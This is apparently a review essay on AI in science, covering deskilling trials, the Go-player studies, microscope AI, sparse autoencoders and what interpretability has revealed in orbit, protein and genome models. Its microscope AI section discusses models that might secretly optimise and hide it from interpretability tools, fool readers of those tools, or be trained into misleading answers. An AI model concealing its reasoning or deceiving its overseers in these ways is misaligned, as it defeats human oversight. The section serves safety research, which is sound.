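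*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) uses a statistical method called difference-in-differences to illustrate the problem. Suppose a city starts a job-training scheme and its employment rate rises from 60 to 66 per cent, while the rate in a city without a scheme rises from 58 to 62. The method subtracts the second city's rise from the first's and attributes the remaining 2 points to the scheme. This is correct only if the two rates would have risen equally without the scheme. If the first city's rate was already rising 2 points a year faster, the scheme may have achieved nothing. Unlike a student who has only learned to run the software, one who has worked through such cases by hand can tell whether AI-written code tests this assumption properly.

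A field could easily miss this decline. If careers last 35 years and the same number of people retire each year, a field that stopped training competent judges today would still have about 71 per cent of its current ones in ten years.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI could cause a different kind of skill loss from those science has often coped with. In the past, specialists or toolmakers usually kept the skills that other scientists gave up, and humans still judged the results. AI can take over the whole process, including the checking. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that AI models learn from published text, which leaves out expertise that people gain by doing research. If people stopped doing the work, that expertise might disappear altogether. AI agents might eventually gain some of it from their own experiments, but people would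 still lack it.

### A trial with programmers

The most direct test of whether beginners learn less with AI comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half the participants, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. They then took a quiz without AI on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors.

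The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which equals 0.738 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about 77 per cent of the people who worked without AI would have beaten the AI group's average. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

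The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned. Being able to find errors also helps people notice when an AI's code is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
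|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more interested in learning.

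Other experiments suggest that the way people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. By contrast, in a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

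*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This raw comparison is weak evidence that AI caused the difference, because people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. A more reliable finding is that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do alone. A supervisor who judges a student by AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate what the student can do alone.

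### Doctors working without AI again

Experienced people might also lose their skills. Researchers looked for this loss in two studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps (growths that sometimes become cancerous) on the doctor's screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some or all of the fall.

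*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found almost no change in the inexperienced group between the two periods without AI.

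The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software, but their study can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall to roughly 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the two periods without AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

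### How far the results apply to scientists

No comparable trial seems to have tested whether AI weakens researchers' own skills. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), which draws on evidence from PhD researchers, notes that doctoral work both produces results and trains the person doing it. To show how AI might affect that training, it cites an experiment in which practising with a general-purpose chatbot lowered people's later unaided performance. A version designed for teaching largely avoided the problem.

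The programming trial supports only the claim that people learn less from a task when an AI does the thinking. That probably applies to a doctoral student learning a new statistical method, which is a similar task. But the programmers had about half an hour, received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, while a doctoral student has years to return to a method and expects to answer questions about it. The trial doesn't show whether such a gap in learning would persist over a doctorate.

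Scientists may also delegate much more than these programmers did. The assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the programmers had to type requests to it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because the people using them don't have to work out what to ask. A student has even less to do when an agent carries out a whole project.

The colonoscopy studies give little evidence that senior scientists who use AI will lose their judgement. Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, while deciding whether an experiment answers the right question takes different skills. Any decline in the Polish study may also have come from reduced attention.

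### How professional Go players improved

Strong AI can also make people more skilled. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a later program, KataGo, to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's gave 52, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

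The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, a move that created a new sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1, even though familiar moves had improved too.

Go players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this. About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence never seen before by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement. The study compares periods and has no group of players without access to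 AI, but AI is the most likely cause because the improvement came suddenly after decades of little progress.

These results show that players learned to handle new positions, which is one sign of understanding, but they leave open whether the players could explain their moves.

How much Go players learned from AI programs may have depended on how much of the programs' analysis they could see. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examines 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Play improved only slightly after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see the program's moves but little else. It improved much more after October 2017, when open-source programs let them try any move, see how it changed the estimated chance of winning and explore the likely replies. Some of the later improvement may have come from the extra time players had to study.

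Even these programs did not explain in words why a move was good. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) think this is why the best players changed their openings more than weaker professionals did: they were better able to work out the reasons. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi (2023) found that players of all levels learned from AI but that less skilled ones gained more. Both findings can be true because the first concerns which openings players adopted and the second concerns how much their decisions improved.

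The improvement also made play less varied. Choi and colleagues examined the first eight moves in each corner of the board. The four most common patterns had made up about 8 to 13 per cent of the total, and their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. A standard measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. People can therefore become more skilled while also developing the monoculture that Messeri and Crockett fear.

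### Practising without help

Go players had good reasons to keep practising. Using a program during a match is cheating, so studying with one helps only if it improves the player's own decisions. Players could test an idea on the program and see the effect at once, then try it in a real game and find out whether they won.

Scientists usually work under different conditions from Go players. A researcher can get credit for a paper even if an AI did the analysis, and may wait years to learn whether an idea was right. No program can score a new hypothesis as reliably as KataGo scores a move. Mathematicians get feedback closer to what Go players have, because Lean can immediately check whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether an unfinished approach is promising.

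Heidari and Mohseni want early-career researchers to choose questions, carry out methods, correct errors and interpret results without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. They could then delegate more to AI. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends having students reproduce known results by hand, even when a model can predict them, much as schools still teach arithmetic although calculators exist.

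Such rules are hard to enforce when people work alone. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Doctoral students have more reason than these participants to want the skills, but they are also under pressure to publish. As with their labels for results, Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely mainly on what others can test in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. They also want institutions to reward senior scientists for training others, even if those scientists publish less as a result.

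## Microscope AI

Training rules let AI systems do much of the research and are meant to keep people able to judge it. An older proposal, microscope AI, gives the AI a smaller role. Developers train a model to predict data but never let it act. Researchers then look inside the model to find out what it has learned about the world, and people decide what to do with that knowledge.

The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal computations to work out what they represent and do. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, replied that Hubinger had described his views accurately, and credited Nick Cammarata with the name "microscope AI".

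### Looking inside instead of asking

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Olah thought safety researchers had accepted too readily that developers would build agents, despite the dangers. He used Google Translate to explain the alternative, microscope AI. People normally use Google Translate to translate text from one language to another. With microscope AI, a linguist could instead examine everything the network had learned about the two languages, including patterns missing from grammar books.

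Suppose medical researchers want to know why some patients recover from an infection faster than others. They train a network on old hospital records until it predicts recovery times well, but they don't use it to treat or advise anyone. They look inside the network and find a signal that tracks the ratio of two blood proteins. They turn this into a hypothesis about patients, test it in a new study, and leave doctors to decide whether to change the treatment.

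Hubinger's later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), adds a check during training. Developers use interpretability tools to verify that the model isn't optimising, which means searching through options for the one that best achieves some goal. They stop training if they find that it is.

Microscope AI is useful only if people come to understand something the model has learned, because the goal is that understanding rather than the model's predictions. Heidari and Mohseni's imaginary oracle, by contrast, would be useful even if nobody understood its answers. The microscope proposal therefore matters for science as well as for safety.

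### Why a microscope might be safer

Steven Byrnes gave the main safety argument in the comments under Hubinger's post. A model that does not work out the consequences of its outputs cannot choose those outputs to manipulate or deceive anyone. An agent has to work out consequences, since even a robot vacuum cleaner must predict where its motor commands will take it. Whether an AI that answers questions does so depends on how its developers build it.

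For example, suppose a company trains a chatbot on readers' ratings. An answer that makes readers feel well informed scores highly even if it is wrong, so training can push the chatbot towards producing that feeling. A network trained to predict old hospital records is scored only on how well it matches them, not on how readers react. Byrnes thought people should separately build the interface for reading the network, so that training never shapes what the reader sees.

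Another commenter, Ofer, objected that developers also train a microscope to produce outputs, such as the next word in a text, and that only the way people use the model afterwards makes it a microscope. He is right that leaving a model unconnected does not make its training safe, and he concluded that developers should use only safe training procedures. Byrnes considered it an open question whether such a procedure exists for a very capable model.

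Part of the difficulty is that prediction may require optimisation. To predict a chess grandmaster's moves, a model has to find good moves, possibly by searching for them. Hubinger's survey argues more generally that a model able to work out someone's best action is probably running some kind of optimisation. There may be no clear line between modelling the world and optimising. Even if there is one, a model might start to optimise, and learn to hide it, before tools could detect it.

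Searching for chess moves is harmless in itself. A model would be dangerous if it developed a goal of its own and understood that people would inspect it. That seems unlikely for a network trained only on protein structures, and less unlikely for one trained on a large part of the internet. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested giving the model almost no information about the world. Byrnes replied that this might be safer, but that such a model could not help anyone understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

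Developers could also undermine Byrnes's argument by rewarding models for being readable. Olah and his co-authors had warned that training a model to look right in an interpretability tool might teach it to fool the tool's users. Something similar could happen if researchers asked a chatbot to explain what they had found inside a model, and Byrnes's argument would not cover this case because the chatbot would be choosing words for a reader. The argument also does not cover misuse by people, who could extract a recipe for a poison from a harmless model.

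### Sparse autoencoders

To read a network, researchers record its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce for each input. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have neurons. In this account, each concept has its own direction, a fixed ratio between the activations of many neurons, and the directions overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that some concepts don't correspond to a single direction.

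A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which people can then examine one by one. Its standard form has three equations:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here h is the list of activations and z is the list of feature strengths. The first equation encodes the activations by multiplying them by a table of weights W, adding the numbers b, and replacing any negative result with zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the features, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the average loss small.

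For example, a network might have two neurons, and its autoencoder three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4) and λ is 0.1, the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The third feature alone, at strength 5, also rebuilds them exactly, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Its penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours using the third feature alone.

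A strength of 4.95 lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.4975. The rebuilt activations are (2.97, 3.96), so the squared error is 0.0025, and the penalty is 0.495. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. The directions all have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

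Real autoencoders can have millions of features, all unlabeled. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those inputs have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of language models, counts such a guess as weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the guess correctly predicts how the feature will respond to new examples, including near misses designed to expose a wrong guess.

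Skipping these tests could easily produce the illusion of understanding that worries Messeri and Crockett. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, features from networks with randomised weights, which had learned nothing, sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks.

### Finding a concept and testing it

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can look for it directly. Suppose they want to know whether the hospital network represents fever. They average its activations over patients with a fever, which gives (4, 1), and over patients without one, which gives (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so the candidate direction for fever lies along the first neuron.

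This simple method may even work better than an autoencoder when people know which concept they are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of controlling which language a model writes in. Directions found by subtracting averages scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a similar method that used autoencoder features. But the two methods acted on different layers of the network, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Autoencoders can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which matters more for discovery.

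A direction that separates two groups of patients shows that the network contains information distinguishing them, but not that it uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the direction and see whether the prediction changes as expected. If the network uses fever to predict a slow recovery, reducing the fever signal should shorten the predicted recovery time.

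With an autoencoder, researchers change the feature strengths from z to z′ and set the activations to h + D(z′ − z). In the two-neuron example, switching off the third feature turns (3, 4) into (0.03, 0.04). This remainder is the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and it can be large in real models. If researchers instead replaced the activations with the autoencoder's output for z′, (0, 0), they would also delete the remainder and could not tell which change had affected the prediction.

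Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which a successful intervention is misleading. As a simple illustration, suppose a network's first neuron is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second neuron is normally 0 for every input, but would change the answer if it became active. A researcher tests the diagonal direction between them by copying its value from an input with the concept, (1, 0), to an input without it, (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is now active and the answer changes, so the direction seems to carry the concept, even though the network never normally uses this route.

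Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a network doesn't use a feature when it does. If the network computes something in two places, switching off one may have no effect on the answer, even though the network normally uses both. Researchers therefore need to trace the steps between the feature and the answer as well as measure the final effect.

These tests examine the network, but a microscope is supposed to reveal something about the world. Olah compared a trained network to a telescope, through which people learn about the stars. But a network can also learn accidental patterns in its data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An intervention would correctly show that such a model uses fingers, but a biologist would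 learn nothing about fish from that result. This is why the medical researchers in the earlier example need a new study.

### Replacing part of a network with a formula

In symbolic distillation, researchers fit a short formula to signals inside a trained network. The method works best if they design the network so that each part handles only a few quantities. For instance, a network that predicts the motion of planets might have one part that looks at two planets at a time and passes on a single number. After training, the researchers record what goes into that part and what comes out:

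| Mass of first planet | Mass of second planet | Distance | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |

A program then tries combinations of simple operations, such as multiplication and division, and scores each formula for accuracy and brevity. Here the signal is proportional to the product of the masses, and doubling the distance divides it by four. The formula is 2m₁m₂/r², which has the form of Newton's law of gravity. The factor of 2 may have no physical meaning, because the rest of the network can cancel it by halving the signal.

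Real signals are noisy, and a long enough formula could fit all the noise, so the program favours short ones. The researchers can check the result by replacing that part of the network with the formula and testing whether the network still predicts well, preferably for distances outside the range of the training data.

Researchers could also search for a formula in the original data without training a network, but the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of quantities. A network with suitable parts divides the problem into smaller ones. The method is less suitable for a language model, because there is no obvious reason why its activations would follow short formulas. The formula may also need an explanation, like the dark-matter equation that Kyle Cranmer said lacked a story.

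### Competition from agents

Olah agreed that agents would probably be more useful. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he considered microscopes the least important of four ways interpretability could improve safety, behind checking models for faults, designing them deliberately and giving feedback on how they reach their answers. He still hoped that machine-learning researchers might change direction, or that a group with a long lead over its rivals could use microscopes for a while without being overtaken.

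Since then, the leading companies have chosen to build agents. OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof within days. Interpreting a network feature by feature is slower, and a company that did only that would probably lose customers to one that sold agents.

Hubinger's survey offers the partial reply that the answer depends on the task. An AI used only as a microscope can't control a robot or make millions of small decisions. But if only a few important decisions are needed, such as which drug to test, people can make them themselves, and better knowledge may be all they need. They could also use that knowledge to design other systems safely.

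Competition from AI agents matters less in science, because tools such as AlphaFold don't take actions, and biologists can study their internals without giving anything up. But few people know enough about machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject to do this well, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Laboratories that use microscope AI alongside agents gain understanding but not the original safety benefit, because they are still running agents.

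### Concepts that people do not have

A network might also predict well by using concepts that no person has. Olah thought that very simple models are easy to read, while somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He expected models close to human ability to have clear, familiar concepts, and models far beyond it to have clear but alien ones. His evidence was that stronger image-recognition networks had been easier to interpret than weaker ones.

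In a later review under the post, Daniel Filan questioned how much this evidence showed. He noted that humans have concepts that other humans understand, yet neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the wiring of a brain. He also pointed out that Go players had learned from the moves of superhuman programs but, as far as he knew, not from the programs' internals.

An unfamiliar method may still be understandable. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which in effect turns numbers into rotations, instead of carrying digits as a person might. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. Researchers worked this out only after training the network,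 but the mathematics was familiar.

Researchers have also taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. These examples show that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, though a small arithmetic network is little evidence of how many of a very capable model's concepts they could learn. Olah expected a gradual increase in the effort needed to learn each useful concept, rather than a sudden limit, and thought people might at some point decide it was not worth the effort.

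### How much of a model people can read

Olah hoped researchers could eventually translate a whole network into something like computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux operating system's core but faithful and readable. In the same discussion, his colleague Gabriel Goh proposed testing whether a translation is faithful by checking that it can replace the original network without making the answers less accurate.

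Sparse autoencoders have fallen well short of that. In one test reported by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger autoencoder would make smaller errors, but one large enough to have a separate feature for every example would explain nothing.

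The features themselves can be unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't activate for "short", because a feature for that word activates instead. They also report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) from the third feature or from the first two. Training favours the third because it gives a lower sparsity penalty, not because the network works that way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions that keep some of their random starting values. Simple classifiers limited to five features performed only 3 to 8 per cent worse with the partly random versions. A feature's success in such a classifier is therefore poor evidence that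 the network uses that feature.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who contributed to Sharkey and colleagues' review, once hoped that researchers could reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In 2025 he said he no longer saw a way to understand them that deeply and reliably, though he still considered partial methods valuable. His team turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by whether they help with a particular task.

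Evidence from 2026 partly supports him. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only transcripts of its behaviour. More encouragingly, researchers have retrained language models together with an autoencoder whose features are kept at right angles to one another. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, because each set of activations then has only one description.

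Scientists can benefit from a model even if they never understand all of it. If they find one plausible concept in a network, they can test it in a laboratory, and the test is just as good if they don't understand the rest of the network. The safety check in Hubinger's survey requires understanding much more of the model, because showing that it contains no hidden optimisation means ruling that out everywhere. Current tools are therefore much closer to making microscope AI useful as a source of ideas than to making it a guarantee of safety.

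### Helping to build stronger models

A final objection is that understanding how models work can help people build more powerful ones, including agents. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways this might happen, such as skipping computations that don't affect the answer or choosing better training data. Olah accepted the risk but thought the benefits would outweigh it. He argued that if understanding models turned out to be the best way to improve them, developers would also have a reason to understand what they were building.

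Olah doubted that this would speed up progress soon. His team had found a group of neurons that detect curved surfaces in an image model, and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Someone else had randomly added layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. But when Olah asked leading machine-learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. The interpretability methods that spread fastest may therefore be the ones that also make models more capable.

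Byrnes distinguished knowing what a trained model has learned from knowing why a certain design learns well, and he thought that only the second does much to make AI more powerful. Olah replied that many people expect the first to lead to the second. The link is weak for a model of proteins, because people mostly learn biology from it. It is stronger for general models, since the tools that reveal what such a model knows can also show its developers where it performs poorly.

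## What has been learned by reading scientific models

Researchers have looked inside models of planets, proteins, genomes and blood DNA, as well as a chess program, to find out what they had learned. The results fall into three groups. A rediscovery shows that a model contains something people already knew, which helps test the method but adds no scientific knowledge. An extension adds a new example to a familiar category, such as a missing label in a protein database or a new sign of a known disease. A new mechanism is a new explanation of how something in the world works, supported by evidence from outside the model. People who hope microscope AI will preserve human understanding of science are mainly hoping for new mechanisms.

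### Recovering the law of gravity

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos et al., 2022) trained a graph neural network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. This kind of network has a separate part for calculating how one object affects another. Applying symbolic distillation to that part produced an equation equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The method also recovered the masses of the bodies.

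However, the network's design already included Newton's laws of motion, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. The network had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and distance, but not how forces change the bodies' motion. Scientists in a field whose basic laws are unknown could not build in as much.

The same technique has produced at least one formula that was new to people. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that researchers extracted an equation that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. This appears to be the equation that Kyle Cranmer said lacked a story. The network was trained on a detailed computer simulation, so the equation describes that simulation, and astronomers would need other evidence that it holds in the real universe.

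### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested a model that did not have Newton's laws built in. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

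Kepler's laws predicted orbits very well. Newton's theory explains those orbits using the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which Vafa and colleagues call the state. Suppose one sequence records a planet every week and another records an identical planet every six months, and both end with the planet in the same place and moving in the same way. The sequences look different but end in the same state, so a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should give the same answer for both to any question that depends only on the state.

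The researchers turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in data one way rather than another. They created 100 small datasets, each assigning numbers to orbits using a different simple formula based on the state. They trained the model a little further on each dataset and looked at its answers for other orbits. It often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

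They also tested whether the model could learn to predict gravitational forces. When they trained it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the two bodies. Unlike Newton's law, this formula does not include distance.

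The search for a formula found the correct law in every sample when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true state as its input. The search therefore works when a model's predictions follow the law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb, each good for a particular task.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict legal moves, which was all its original training required.

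The planetary data may have allowed a similar shortcut. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a simple ellipse, and a model could predict its path from geometry alone. A model might be more likely to represent forces if it were trained on data in which planets disturb one another's orbits. The experiment shows that a model can predict very accurately without learning the underlying mechanism, but it doesn't show that transformers can never learn one.

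*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, says the reason for the failure was still unclear and examines the role of inductive biases. It describes the earlier study as finding that gravitational forces failed to emerge in the model's internal representations. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Vafa and colleagues tested how the model adapted to new tasks and did not read its activations. The model might have contained some information about forces that it did not use.

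The result is still a serious problem for microscope AI, which can only show what a model contains. High accuracy is not a good reason to expect that a model contains a scientific law. The five formulas were easy to reject because physicists already know the right one. In a field without a known answer, a researcher who extracted a formula from a single sample could easily mistake it for a discovery. Repeating the extraction on several samples would help, since a formula that changes from one sample to the next is probably not a law.

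### Missing labels in protein databases

There are many more unanswered questions about proteins than about planetary orbits, and biologists can compare a model's features with large databases. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features for each of the model's layers, which have 320 neurons each.

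Simon and Zou compared the autoencoder's features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins, such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label reasonably well, while at most 46 neurons did. The features covered 143 biological concepts and the neurons only 15. When Simon and Zou scrambled the model's weights and repeated the analysis, no features matched these concepts, although hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. The autoencoder is therefore unlikely to have simply found the biological concepts in the raw sequences.

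Matching a feature to an existing label only rediscovers something known, so Simon and Zou also looked at cases where a feature was active but the Swiss-Prot database had no label. One feature responds to a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing a label. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a type of protein-cutting enzyme, and InterPro's data again supported this.

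These corrections were useful, but other biologists had already recorded the information in InterPro. In a third case, which could be new, a feature was active near the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the proteins had labels for these binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where the sites might be in the others. They say these suggestions need further validation.

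They also tested whether the model uses some of its features. Collagen, the main protein in tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they strengthened a feature for this pattern at one glycine, the model also gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. This confirms that the feature affects predictions in the expected way, though biologists have long known about the pattern.

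Fewer than 20 per cent of all the features matched a Swiss-Prot label. Some of the others may represent biology that nobody has described, and some may be noise. There is plenty of room for discoveries. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries in 2025. Finding each pattern in the laboratory takes a lot of work.

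But a discovery about sequence patterns might not explain how proteins work. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together, not the physics of folding. The orbit model similarly succeeded without Newton's law. In one analysis of attention, the part of a transformer that determines which positions in a sequence influence one another, up to 63 per cent of the strongest links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3 per cent expected by chance. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, cautions that this doesn't prove the model relies on the protein's structure to make its predictions.

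*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies the same method to a model trained to predict how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. The model's features corresponded to known causes of stability, such as bonds between sulphur atoms, and to some amino acids that researchers had not previously linked to stability. The study describes these amino acids as candidates. A laboratory could test one by changing it and measuring whether the nanobody becomes less stable. Experts had to work out by hand what most of the features meant.

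### A virus detector in a genome model

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers did not train it to identify prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome, but when they examined it with a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature associated with prophages.

*LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on a separate set of genomes. In some genomes it was active in the prophage regions and almost nowhere else. In others it was noisy or responded to regions that were not prophages. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's output scored 0.680. The feature detects prophages, but "prophage" doesn't fully describe what activates it, and anyone who had looked only at the genomes with clean results would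 have overestimated how well it works.

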